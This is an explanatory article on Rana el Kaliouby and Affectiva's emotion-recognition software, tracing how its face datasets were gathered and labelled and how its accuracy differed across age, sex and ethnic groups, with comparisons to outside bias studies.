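# Rana el Kaliouby on bias and diverse data in emotion AI

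## Before 2013: how software learned to read faces, and from whose faces

Rana el Kaliouby (born 1978) is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and co-founder of Affectiva, whose software infers emotional states from video of people's faces. She studied at the American University in Cairo, earned her doctorate at Cambridge, and then joined the MIT Media Lab, where she worked on wearable glasses to help autistic people read expressions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she founded Affectiva in 2009 with Rosalind Picard, then a Media Lab colleague. She became Affectiva's chief executive in 2016, and the Swedish firm Smart Eye bought the company in 2021. She now invests in AI start-ups at Blue Tulip Ventures, which she co-founded, and hosts the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*.

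Affectiva called its field emotion AI, meaning software that infers emotional or mental states from faces, voices or other signals. Since the early 2010s el Kaliouby has argued that such software will work for everyone only if its makers train and test it on varied faces, and she later argued that the people who build it must be varied too. Her concern is algorithmic bias, which here means results that are systematically worse or skewed for some groups. Such bias can enter at almost any stage of development.

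### From a video frame to a named emotion

Affectiva's program worked on video one frame at a time. McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016), in *AFFDEX SDK*, a paper with el Kaliouby among its authors, describe four steps:

1. An algorithm finds each face in the frame and places 34 landmark points on it. If its confidence in the landmarks is too low, it drops the face.
2. The program turns the patch of image around the landmarks into a list of numbers that record where brightness changes, and in which direction. A raised lip corner bends the edge of the mouth, and the numbers shift with it.
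3. A separate classifier for each facial movement converts those numbers into a score from 0 (absent) to 100 (present).
4. The program combines the movement scores into scores for seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to detect whether something, such as a smile, is present in an image. People supply the labels, mostly using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen that lists facial movements as numbered action units. Action unit 12 is a pull of the lip corner, and action unit 4 is a lowered brow. The codes describe only the movement, not what the person feels. In *Crowdsourcing Facial Responses to Online Videos* (2012), McDuff, El Kaliouby and Picard reported that a coder needs almost 100 hours of training to be certified, and then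 one to three hours to code each minute of video. This largely explains why early datasets were small.

Once coders have labelled the frames, developers use some of them to train the classifier, and an optimisation procedure adjusts it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They keep other labelled frames as test data, to measure how often the finished classifier agrees with the coders. The test frames should show different people, since a classifier can do better on faces that were in its training data. An answer counts as correct if it matches the coder's label, so if coders misread the faces of some group, the classifier will learn to misread them too, and those errors will count as correct answers in the test.

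Inferring an emotion from a facial movement is a separate problem from detecting the movement. Affectiva based its combinations of action units on EMFACS, a 1983 scheme in which Friesen and Ekman matched action units to emotions. In a handbook chapter on face recognition, Tian, Kanade and Cohn note that an expression can also convey intention, thinking or physical effort, and that context, voice and culture all help a person interpret it. So a company can collect enough varied faces to detect a lowered brow in anybody and still not know whether the person is angry or just concentrating. The successor toolkit, *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022), relies mainly on deep learning, in which a neural network learns its own features from images, but it still outputs both action units and basic emotions, so the same problem remains.

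### How a narrow sample becomes a bias

If almost all the training faces are young, a classifier might learn to treat the fold between nose and cheek as good evidence of a smile, because on those faces the fold appears mostly when people smile. Many older faces have the fold all the time, so the classifier could mistake them for smiling. Training would not correct this error, because there would be too few older faces for it to noticeably raise the overall error rate.

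Testing ought to catch this, but developers often draw the test faces from the same pool as the training faces. In an invented test set of 1,000 faces, 900 come from group A and 100 from group B. If the classifier reads 95% of group A correctly (855 faces) and 65% of group B (65 faces), the developer can truthfully report 92% accuracy. Yet a person in group B is seven times as likely to be misread as a person in group A (35% against 5%). Even if the classifier misread every face in group B, overall accuracy would still be 85.5%.

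The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each group, known as subgroup accuracy. This needs both a varied training set and a varied, reasonably large test set. With 100 faces from group B, the 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With ten faces, the margin would be around thirty points, making the figure nearly useless.

### Students posing for the camera

In *How we built the world's largest emotion data repository* (2014), el Kaliouby recalls that when she started in the field, the only dataset available for training held fewer than 1,000 images, mostly of undergraduates who posed emotions for course credit. She does not name the dataset, but it was most likely the Cohn-Kanade database, which was the standard resource for years and which she had used in a 2003 paper with P. Michel.

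Her description of the people fits the records. The released part of the database held about 500 image sequences of 100 people aged 18 to 30, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*; 65% were women, 15% were African-American and 3%, or three people, were Asian or Latino. All 100 were university students, and an experimenter told them to perform 23 facial displays, according to NIST's *Biometric Database*. Her count is less precise. It matches the number of sequences in the released part, but Kanade, Cohn and Tian (2000), in *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis*, describe a full collection of 2,105 sequences from 182 adults, and each sequence contains several frames.

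Posing caused problems even for software used only on students. Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, who revised the database, acknowledged in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (2010) that its emotion labels were not well validated, because they referred to what the experimenter had requested. If a student was asked for fear and produced something else, the label was still fear. The sequences also ran from a neutral face to the peak of an expression, under controlled light, so they offered little training data for faint or passing expressions. Posed expressions can also differ from natural ones. M. E. Hoque and Picard compared acted with natural frustration in 2011 and found that many people smile when they are really frustrated, which most of us would not do if asked to act it.

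The 2012 paper by McDuff and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much worse a smile classifier did outside the laboratory. They trained it on two existing image collections, one of them the extended Cohn-Kanade set, and tested it on held-out Cohn-Kanade frames and on webcam recordings of people at their own computers. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen smiling frame higher than a randomly chosen frame without a smile; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.979 on the laboratory frames and 0.899 on the webcam frames, so the laboratory score was a poor guide to performance in people's homes. How much of the drop came from the difference between posed and spontaneous smiles is unknown, because the webcam recordings also differed in lighting, head angle and resolution.

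### The Forbes webcam experiment

"We needed a lot of spontaneous data," el Kaliouby said in KUNM's *How Did That Ad Make You Feel?* (2012). Advertisers provided a way to get it, because they wanted to know how viewers reacted to commercials, and testing commercials produced recordings of those reactions. In early 2011 the US National Science Foundation gave Affectiva $150,000 to develop an online version of its technology, according to Research Live's *Forbes.com uses Affectiva software to gauge ad reaction*. That March, the company and MIT launched a public trial through *Forbes* magazine's website.

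Visitors to the Forbes application chose among three Super Bowl commercials, for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen. If they agreed, their webcam recorded them while they watched, and a server scored each frame for smiling. Within five seconds of the end, they could compare their smiles with other viewers'. McDuff, Picard and El Kaliouby (2011) stressed in *Crowdsourced data collection of facial responses* that this involved no scheduling, payment or recruitment. Dave Berman, then Affectiva's chief executive, said in MediaPost's *Face Time* that "we can tell how anyone is feeling about anything", though he added that the application read only smiles.

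In her 2014 account, el Kaliouby says the trial collected 3,000 facial responses in less than three days. But in the 2012 paper, McDuff and colleagues report 3,268 usable videos over 54 days, and the scale of their daily chart stops at 400, so any three days could have produced at most about 1,200. She may have been counting recordings that later proved unusable, but 3,000 is suspiciously close to the total for all 54 days. Either way, this was a lot of spontaneous data for the time, when laboratory studies typically had fewer than 100 participants.

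The crowd was less varied than the numbers might suggest. Going by internet addresses, 65% of the usable videos came from North America, 21% from Europe, 7% from Asia and 1.4% (46 videos) from Africa. Women were the main subject in 34%. The researchers did not know how many people they had recorded, since a viewer could watch all three commercials, or one of them repeatedly; the 3,268 videos came from 1,495 distinct addresses. This matters for later claims because Affectiva went on to measure its growing collection in "face videos", and each face video is one recording, not necessarily of a new person.

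The setting, however, varied enormously. Faces were smaller in the frame than in the laboratory sets and much darker, with an average brightness of 84 against 168 for the extended Cohn-Kanade images. (Brightness here depends on the room's lighting, the camera and the viewer's skin, and the researchers did not separate them.) They also threw out every video in which the tracking software failed to find a face in at least 90% of frames, which cut 5,268 completed sessions to 3,268. This is sensible for studying smiles, but if the tracker failed more often on, say, dark skin in a dim room, the filter disproportionately removed those viewers before anyone described who was in the dataset. The published breakdown by gender and continent covers only the remaining videos.

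### AM-FED, the part that outsiders could check

In 2013 the team released a portion of the Forbes recordings to other researchers. McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues, in *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)* (2013), describe 242 videos containing 168,359 frames. An MIT ethics committee had approved the collection in advance. Viewers first gave access to their webcam and let MIT and Affectiva use the video internally; a further, optional consent covered sharing it with the wider research community. If a viewer quit partway, the server deleted the recording at once. Viewers gave the sharing consent for 489 videos, about 7% of those collected, and the team hand-labelled 242 of these because coding took so much effort. The public set therefore consists of people who came across a webcam experiment, agreed to it, and did not mind strangers studying their faces. (The papers differ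 on the basic count, too. Here 5,268 people made 6,729 videos, while the 2012 paper has 5,268 videos and an unknown number of people.)

At least three of 16 FACS-trained coders labelled each frame independently, and another trained person reviewed the results. The coders marked ten symmetrical action units, four one-sided ones, two head movements, smiles, general expressiveness, the viewer's gender, and frames where tracking had failed. They agreed fairly well on smiles, with a reliability of 0.78 where 1 is perfect, and least on one-sided dimpling and the raised upper lip.

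The commercials were meant to be funny, and the labels reflect that. A majority of coders saw a smile in 37,623 frames, spread over 180 of the 242 videos. They saw a lowered brow in only 22 videos, a wrinkled nose in three frames and a downturned mouth in one. Schemes like EMFACS associate a wrinkled nose with disgust and a downturned mouth with sadness, so AM-FED gave developers almost no examples for detecting either emotion.

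For other researchers to beat, McDuff and colleagues published baseline results from classifiers that they had trained on similar web recordings:

| Movement | Videos in which coders saw it | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 180 | 0.90 |
| Outer eyebrow raise | 50 | 0.72 |
| Lowered brow | 22 | 0.70 |

The smile result is good, but the two eyebrow results are well below it. All three probably overstate performance a little, because the test left out frames in which some coders, but no more than half, saw the movement. A frame counted as showing a movement if more than half of the coders saw it, and as lacking it if none did.

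Each of these figures is an average over everyone in the set. The authors tabulated gender (140 men and 102 women), glasses (86 videos) and facial hair (37 videos), but on age and ethnicity they wrote only that the viewers came from "a range" of both. They didn't report accuracy separately for men and women, although they had the labels to do so. Comparing accuracy by age or ethnicity would have required someone to code the faces again, and because only 22 videos showed a lowered brow, splitting them would have left a handful of people in each group. *AM-FED+*, by McDuff, Amr and el Kaliouby, describes a later release of 1,044 videos, 545 of them fully coded, with gender for all and age and country for 77%. Country is a weak stand-in for ethnicity or skin tone, particularly in a place as mixed as the United States.

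## 2013 to 2026: what Affectiva claimed about its global dataset

After the Forbes trial worked, advertisers paid Affectiva to repeat it around the world. The company announced its first million face videos in *Face Video Milestone!* (2013), up from about 25,000 two years earlier, and kept publishing new totals. The figures below come from that announcement, el Kaliouby's 2014 account, Gabi Zijderveld's *The World's Largest Emotion Database* (2017), Affectiva's *Science Deep Dive Series* (2018), a November 2021 Affectiva press release, the undated *Unlocking Human Insights*, and Affectiva's home page in 2026.

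| Date | Published total | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1 million face videos | over 58 | Affectiva |
| November 2014 | over 2 million facial videos | over 75 | el Kaliouby |
| April 2017 | 5,313,751 face videos | 75 | Zijderveld |
| October 2018 | over 7 million faces | no figure | Affectiva |
| November 2021 | over 11.5 million consumer responses | 90 | Affectiva |
| Undated, after the 2021 takeover | 14.7 million face videos | 90 | Affectiva |
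| 2026 | 17.4 million face videos | 90 | Affectiva |

The changing units all seem to mean recordings. In *Our Labelling Team* (2017), Affectiva explained that what it called faces "are really 'face videos'".

The totals do not always agree. Affectiva (2014) said the two million came from 80 countries, nine days before el Kaliouby said "75+". *Event detection ultra large scale clustering of facial expressions*, a company paper on 1.5 million videos, gives "over 94 countries" in its abstract and 90 in the summary above it. The worst discrepancy is on the website of iMotions, a sister company under Smart Eye, which hosts a reworked copy of Zijderveld's 2017 post, *What Drives Affectiva's Facial Expression Analysis Tools?* The copy gives more than 13 million videos at the top and 5,313,751 a few paragraphs down, both for the same 38,944 hours of recording. The hours work out at about 26 seconds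 per video for 5.3 million videos, which fits a television commercial, but under 11 seconds for 13 million, so somebody probably updated the number of videos and forgot the hours. Another iMotions page, *AI Driven Ad and Entertainment Testing*, gives 18 million faces where Affectiva gives 17.4 million.

Affectiva's home page also claims "18 years of data". The company was founded in 2009, so this is probably the total playing time of its videos. *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* (Girard and McDuff, 2017), which shares some of its recordings with work by el Kaliouby, gives a frame rate of 14 per second. At that rate, the 8 billion frames claimed on the same page would run for 18 years. But Affectiva gave the same two figures when it had 14.7 million videos, so it seems to have updated only the number of videos since then.

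This looks like careless editing rather than invention. Girard and McDuff report nearly 1.5 million participants over five years from research facilities alone. Most of them could have watched several ads, so a total of several million videos by 2017 is plausible.

### Paid viewers, and some scraped data

Most of the recordings came from advertising research. *Does Facial Coding Generalize Across Cultures?* (el Kaliouby, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the research company Millward Brown added Affectiva's software to Link, its standard test of commercials, in January 2012, and that Unilever began using the software in every Link test a year later. Respondents who opted in watched a commercial twice while a webcam recorded them. About 60% of Affectiva's studies took place in central locations, mainly because internet connections in emerging markets were too poor for recording at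 home.

Affectiva also got videos from partners in the car, robotics and human resources industries. These were a small addition at first. Zijderveld counted 4.4 million frames of people driving, about 0.2% of the nearly 2 billion frames in the database.

Zijderveld wrote in 2017 that Affectiva had explicitly asked everyone whose face it analysed to opt in, and that it never knew who they were. But in 2018 Affectiva wrote that it had in some cases licensed data, or would "scrape public online data sources to augment the data". The passage is about cars and gives no amounts, and the scraped data may not have included faces. If it did, those people had not opted in with Affectiva, and the 2017 assurance no longer applied to the whole dataset.

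### Which countries the videos came from

Zijderveld published the ten largest sources in 2017. The shares here are of all 5,313,751 videos.

| Country | Face videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,064,788 | 20.0% |
| United States | 956,311 | 18.0% |
| China | 502,490 | 9.5% |
| Indonesia | 284,015 | 5.3% |
| United Kingdom | 264,957 | 5.0% |
| Brazil | 176,138 | 3.3% |
| Thailand | 162,037 | 3.0% |
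| Philippines | 133,396 | 2.5% |
| Vietnam | 130,610 | 2.5% |
| Germany | 125,876 | 2.4% |

She offered the list as proof that an American company's data need not come mostly from North America and Western Europe. She was right about that, because 43% of the videos came from the six Asian countries and 25% from the United States, Britain and Germany.

The videos were much less evenly spread than "75 countries" suggests, though. These ten countries supplied about 72% of them, which leaves an average of some 23,000 for each of the others. None of the ten is in Africa or the Middle East, so no country in either region can have supplied more than the 2.4% that came from Germany, in tenth place. Girard and McDuff's figures give some idea of Africa's share. Their 866,726 participants included 18,877 South Africans, 13,018 Egyptians, 11,980 Nigerians and 6,918 Kenyans, together about 6%, while India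 alone accounted for 38%. Advertisers' priorities probably explain most of this. By early 2014 more than half of Affectiva's ad tests had taken place in Asia, where Unilever and others were testing heavily, and nobody was choosing countries based on which faces the software read less accurately.

Country totals are also weak evidence of ethnicity and skin tone, as with AM-FED+, and they don't show participants' ages or how many people took part. Girard and McDuff's participants watched between one and ten ads each, and if ten had been typical, 5.3 million videos would have come from about half a million people. Of those who gave their gender, 73% were women. Home studies excluded anyone without a webcam. People without one could take part at the central locations, but only if a research company could recruit them and bring them there.

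### The small part with labels

Affectiva labelled only a small part of its dataset. In 2014 el Kaliouby said about half a million images were labelled, out of two million videos with hundreds of frames each. *Facial Action Unit Detection using Active Learning* (Senechal, McDuff and el Kaliouby, 2015) reports 27,000 labelled videos out of 1.8 million, or 1.5%. By 2021 the number of labelled videos had doubled to about 55,000, but the collection Affectiva advertised had grown about sixfold to 11.5 million responses, so the labelled share had fallen to roughly 0.5%.

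Labelling was slow because people watching commercials mostly sit still. Senechal and colleagues typically had to go through 30 one-minute videos to find a single raised or lowered brow. They therefore used early classifiers to find likely clips, a technique called active learning. The classifiers scored all the videos from 0 to 100, and a program picked out stretches where a brow score rose above 10 for at least two seconds and then fell back. It ranked these by average score and sent the top 27,000 to human coders. About 30% of these clips contained the target movement, compared with less than 2% of the data the coders had labelled without the classifiers. The number of people in the training set for lowered brows rose from 1,800 to 4,800. Affectiva later said the system also selected clips where the classifier was uncertain.

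Using an old classifier to choose training examples for a new one is risky. If the old one barely responded to a lowered brow on older faces, for example, those clips would score under 10 and the coders would never see them. Senechal and colleagues had their test videos labelled in full, without the filter, so such misses would at least lower the measured accuracy, but they did not report accuracy by group.

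Three coders from Affectiva's team in Cairo labelled each video, and the majority decided, as in AM-FED. They also labelled ethnicity, age and gender from appearance. A majority vote corrects one coder's mistake but not a bias in reading faces that all three share, which is a real possibility when a team in one city labels faces from 90 countries.

Those labels can be used to check el Kaliouby's claim in the 2021 press release that "the majority of our data set is not Caucasian today". *Choose Settings Carefully* (Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues, 2021) gives the make-up of the 55,000 labelled videos as 37% Caucasian, 24% East Asian, 14% South Asian, 13% Latin, 9% African and 3% uncertain. So she was right about the labelled videos, although Caucasians were the largest group. For the unlabelled videos, the only evidence is the country totals, which make her claim likely. The categories are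 crude, with none for Middle Eastern or North African faces, so a viewer in Cairo might be labelled Caucasian, African or uncertain.

Her 2014 claim of "ample representation of all ethnicities and cultures" is harder to defend. She published no breakdown, and having many videos of a group did not guarantee that the software read that group well. India was the largest source in both the 2015 and 2017 figures, but *AFFDEX 2.0* reports that the previous version of the software had an average AUC of 0.764 on South Asian faces, the lowest of five ethnic groups, compared with 0.832 on Caucasian faces.

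### Does accuracy scale with the data?

El Kaliouby also wrote in 2014 that Affectiva's experiments showed "very clearly that the accuracy scales with the amount of data". Bishay and colleagues later tested this. They trained the same neural network on growing shares of 40,000 labelled videos and tested it on the same 8,000 others, with equal numbers of positive and negative frames, so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 67.1% with a fifth of the videos, and rose to 72.2%, 74.8%, 75.9% and finally 76.3% as they added each further fifth. The last 8,000 training videos added 0.4 points, less than the one point the researchers gained by switching from greyscale to colour.

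*Which CNNs and Training Settings to Choose for Action Unit Detection?* (2021), a companion paper by the same team, varied the number of people and the number of frames separately. More frames of the same people made almost no difference, but more people, with the total number of frames held constant, improved accuracy. Senechal and colleagues had found much the same in 2015. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 training frames without new people did little, while two to three times as many people raised the AUC by about five points. On the public AM-FED videos, their classifiers beat the 2013 baseline AUC by 0.15 for raised outer brows and 0.04 for smiles, but did no better on lowered brows.

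So the claim holds, with diminishing returns, if "data" means people whose videos were labelled. The millions of unlabelled videos were useful mainly as a pool to search. El Kaliouby's argument for diversity depends on a more specific claim, that adding older Nigerians to the training set, for example, makes the software better at reading older Nigerians. That is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it because they measured average accuracy.

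### Comparing men and women, and one country with another

Researchers also used the recordings to study how expressions differ between groups of people. These comparisons could mislead if the detector missed more smiles in one group, because that group would appear to smile less.

Affectiva's early smile detector missed many smiles in Asia, where viewers often smiled only faintly, especially with a moderator present. El Kaliouby and colleagues retrained it on recordings from Asian markets and ran it again on their existing Asian studies. It found twice as many smiles, with fewer false alarms. Anyone who had compared Asian and American viewers with the old detector could easily have mistaken its errors for a cultural difference. Affectiva reduced the problem for clients by comparing each commercial with others from the same region. If the detector misses a third of smiles in India, it misses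 roughly a third for every Indian commercial, so their ranking should not change much.

*A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017), which el Kaliouby co-wrote, reports a study that recruited 2,106 people in France, Germany, Britain, the United States and China in late 2012. Each watched ten commercials at home. After excluding those who had felt uncomfortable, the researchers analysed 879 women and 983 men. Women smiled in 26.0% of videos and men in 19.7%. Women also raised their inner brows more often (12.5% against 10.4%), but men furrowed their brows more often (22.0% against 19.3%). The frequency of raised outer brows and downturned mouths did not differ significantly. The smiling gap was largest in the United States, at almost nine percentage points, and not significant in France or China. In Britain it was a significant 5.65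 points, although Zijderveld had written five days before the paper appeared that Affectiva found no difference there.

McDuff and colleagues checked their detectors separately on men and women, using 1,571 other videos that people had coded. For furrowed brows, agreement with the coders was nearly identical for the two sexes. For smiles it differed by 0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or about four frames in a hundred. They considered this consistent and did not adjust the results. The error could have widened or narrowed the smiling gap between men and women, depending on whether the detector was missing smiles or registering false ones. The finding that women smile more is still believable, because a large meta-analysis of earlier studies had also found it. The inner-brow result deserves more caution, since the gap is only two points and that detector was almost as uneven as the smile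 detector. The researchers had no data on ethnicity, so they could not run the same check on ethnic groups.

El Kaliouby worked with Girard and McDuff on a much larger comparison, of 740,984 participants in 12 countries. According to Girard and McDuff's summary, people from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more than people from less individualist ones. They also smiled more in research facilities but less at home. Uneven accuracy cannot easily explain that reversal, because a detector that did badly on faces from some country should find too few smiles in both settings, unless the lighting or cameras differed a great deal.

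The simple country rankings in Girard and McDuff's follow-up, which el Kaliouby did not co-author, are more vulnerable to detector errors. Girard and McDuff took the commercial at which each participant smiled most and averaged the share of time spent smiling, which was 12.5% in the United States but 2.4% in India. They tested the detector on 1,333 people as a group, not country by country. Affectiva's software of that generation did worse on South Asian faces, so missed smiles may explain part of India's low score. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the detector should have had similar trouble in Pakistan and Bangladesh, which scored 7.8% and 5.2%.

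## 2017 to 2026: from more faces to accuracy for each group

One of the two stories el Kaliouby tells to explain why a large dataset is not enough also involves missed smiles. In Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an episode of her podcast in which she talks with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, she recalls that one of Affectiva's biggest clients in China called to complain that the software wasn't detecting any smiles among its Chinese users. She says this happened because Affectiva had too few Chinese faces in its data and was "putting everybody in the same bucket" when it tested the software, so a good average hid the failure.

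In 2020 she had explained the Chinese results differently. On The Brainfluence Podcast's *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby* (2020), she said the recordings were flat because people watched the ads with a moderator or a stranger present, and that Chinese viewers reacted as intensely as Americans once Affectiva changed the setting. Both explanations may be right, since her 2017 paper with Kodra mentions moderators as well as a detector that missed faint smiles. But the two problems need different fixes, because training on more Chinese faces can help a classifier spot fainter smiles but can't help it recover smiles that people suppressed. Affectiva published no error rates for Chinese users, before or after, that would show how much each problem mattered.

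The other story is about a European carmaker, and its details vary. In Hendrick's *How to Humanize Technology and Mitigate Bias in AI*, a luxury carmaker sent Affectiva data for testing that showed only blond, blue-eyed people, and Affectiva returned it with the reminder that "your drivers don't all look like this". Heuer (2021), in *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*, quotes her describing a training set of "blue-eyed, blond middle-aged guys". Later that year, in *Can AI Have Emotional Intelligence?*, she told Kirkland about white men with "predominantly blue eyes". Whether the faces were for training or testing matters, because a narrow test set hides errors instead of causing them. Both stories are her own accounts. She names neither client, and she gives no error rate for the carmaker's data either. The stories show how a sample can become skewed, but not how much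 harm that does.

### Her remedy

El Kaliouby's first step is to vary the data. In BizTech's *Dell Technologies World 2019* (2019), she asks for variety in gender, ethnicity and content, and in an interview with MarketBeat (2021) she adds glasses, beards and hijabs, with synthetic faces to fill the gaps. Recording conditions have to vary too. For its in-car software, Affectiva tried several camera positions and allowed for turned heads, cap visors, big sunglasses and hands over faces. Varying the people was harder. Affectiva ran its early in-car tests on 27 drivers, most of them between 35 and 55, and began by asking its own staff to pose the six basic emotions. The drivers supplied 1.16 million frames but came from five ethnic groups, with five or six people per group on average.

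Next, she wants developers to sample the data so that it represents the population. This is sensible for training, but it can make her third step, testing each group separately, harder. If 2% of a carmaker's customers are over 80, a representative sample of 1,000 drivers contains only 20 of them, too few to measure accuracy for that group. The developer has to recruit extra older people for the test and then correct for this when calculating the overall average. Testing by group was a change in practice. When she was a doctoral student, researchers rated an algorithm by a single accuracy score, according to Intel's summary of a podcast interview with her.

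The last step comes after release, when, she told Kirkland, a company must monitor how its model performs, find out why results differ from those in the laboratory, and retrain it if it is biased against a minority group. This is harder in cars because the software, she told MarketBeat, processes everything in real time and records nothing. That protects drivers' privacy, but it leaves no video for a human coder to check for missed expressions. A carmaker would have to recruit drivers who agreed to be recorded, and they might not be representative of all drivers.

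### Affectiva's figures for each group

Affectiva's March 2022 post *How Emotion AI Overcomes the Challenges of Gender Bias* described the company's accuracy for women as "on par" with its accuracy for men and reported notable improvements for older people and people of African and South Asian descent, but gave no accuracy figures. *AFFDEX 2.0* gives average AUCs for detecting facial movements by group, which appears to be the only such breakdown the company has published.

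| Group | Earlier version | AFFDEX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–17 | 0.777 | 0.841 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.884 | 0.887 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.835 | 0.861 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.791 | 0.866 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.654 | 0.710 |
| African | 0.766 | 0.860 |
| Caucasian | 0.832 | 0.866 |
| East Asian | 0.835 | 0.866 |
| Latin | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| South Asian | 0.764 | 0.843 |
| Women | 0.833 | 0.877 |
| Men | 0.833 | 0.870 |

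The claim about men and women is accurate. The gap between the best and worst ethnic groups also shrank, from 7.1 points to 2.3, but a large gap remains between age groups. When the new software compares a frame with a movement to one without, it ranks them wrongly 29% of the time for people over 65 and 11% of the time for people aged 18 to 24. The blog post correctly said that older people's results had improved, but it didn't mention that they were still by far the worst.

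The same paper reports how often the software could track a face at all. The earlier version managed this 92.4% of the time for Caucasian faces and 85.6% for African ones, so it lost African faces almost twice as often. This makes it more likely that the filter on the Forbes recordings, which used an older tracker, removed darker-skinned viewers disproportionately. The new version narrowed the gap to 96.1% against 94.2%. (The authors also describe tracking gains of 9–12% for people with glasses and people over 55, but their own table shows gains of three to five points for them.)

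It is unclear whether varied data caused these improvements, because Affectiva switched to deep learning at the same time and did not publish a test that varied only the share of African or South Asian faces. The paper also doesn't include the number of people each row represents, or results for combined groups such as older African women.

An AUC would not necessarily have revealed the Chinese problem either. Suppose the software reports a smile whenever the score passes 50. Smiles score 80 in one group and 40 in another, where they are fainter, and unsmiling faces score 10 in both. The AUC is a perfect 1 for each group because smiles always score higher than non-smiles, yet the software misses every smile in the second group. Affectiva adjusted each movement's score to give 2% false alarms across all its validation videos combined, but the paper doesn't report the rates of false alarms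 or missed movements by group, which the client in China would have needed.

### What outsiders found

The best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), examined programs that classify gender rather than emotion. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the photographs by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and ran them through programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini told Masters of Scale that she included Face++ to see whether quantity mattered, since the company had access to over a billion face photos. Its program still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

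El Kaliouby introduces these as results about "face ID systems", and Buolamwini clarifies that the programs were guessing whether a face was male or female. Their error rates therefore don't directly measure how well programs detect smiles. Buolamwini's method still applies to smile detection, particularly her decision to look at sex and skin type together. All three programs did better on men and on lighter skin overall, but some did better on darker-skinned men than that pattern would suggest.

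Expression software has also produced racial differences. Lauren Rhue wrote in The Conversation that she ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program rated them three times as contemptuous. Ratios like these can come from very small scores, and nobody knows what the players felt. But even when she matched players by how much they smiled, the programs were more likely to assign a negative emotion to Black players, which is hard to explain without some bias in the software.

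The evidence on sex and age is more mixed. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a competition between expression-reading algorithms, found no major bias by sex or age. One entry detected facial movements with 77.9% accuracy on people under 20, 83.7% on people aged 20 to 39, and 84.3% on everyone older. But a group that starts at 40 is too broad to reveal much about old age, since Affectiva's accuracy falls steeply only after 65. In 2021, Kim and colleagues compared young, middle-aged and older adults and found that all four commercial systems they tested did best on the young and worst on the old, with little difference between men and women.

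Equal accuracy on facial movements also doesn't guarantee fair emotion labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports that OpenFace, a free toolkit, detected pulled lip corners with 88.7% accuracy in men and 88.5% in women in a test on 24,600 images. The paper focuses mainly on the people who label the images, who may be quicker to call a woman happy than a man with the same expression.

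None of these tests measured Affectiva's accuracy by group. In 2020, Dupré and colleagues compared eight commercial programs, including Affectiva's. The programs identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of videos, and human viewers did better. The study compared results by program and type of expression, but not by group of people, so Affectiva's own table remains the main evidence of its accuracy for each group.

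### Does balancing the data work?

*Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) reviewed 26 laboratory datasets with 1,121 participants in total. Most of the papers describing these datasets did not mention ethnicity, and the datasets with reported figures included few Black or Latino people. All but one of the reported average ages were between 20 and 30, probably because researchers kept recruiting their students. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) links data collection practices both to weak performance for some races and skin colours and to the drop in accuracy on spontaneous expressions.

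Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga cite one result that directly supports el Kaliouby's position. Software read women better when its training data contained more of them. But they warn that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. They cite face recognition research in which women's faces were on average more similar to each other than men's, and controlling for features such as beards and make-up did more to even out performance than equalizing the numbers.

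Developers can also reduce bias without collecting new data. Xu and colleagues (2020), whose work is summarised in Biometric Update's *Facial expression recognition’s bias problem is glaring*, trained models on images mostly of white people aged 20 to 39. Cropping and flipping the images to create extra training examples made their basic model more accurate but no fairer. Similarly, extra frames of the same people had done little for Affectiva. The fairest approach was to train the model to separate information about expression from information about age, gender and ethnicity.

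Synthetic faces, which el Kaliouby suggested for filling gaps in data, are now good enough to build whole datasets from. *EMONET-FACE*, a 2025 paper by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, describes more than 200,000 images made with image generators. The researchers asked the generators for 14 ethnic backgrounds, ages from 20 to 80, and 45% men, 45% women and 10% non-binary people. Thirteen annotators with psychology degrees rated a test set of 2,500 images for 40 emotions, with four ratings per image.

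The annotators often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was reasonable for elation and anger, but no better than chance for interest and concentration. The team's own model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of Gemini, all since superseded, gave inconsistent results, partly because the team counted a refusal or an unreadable answer as zero agreement. Only two Gemini models gave usable answers to both kinds of prompt.

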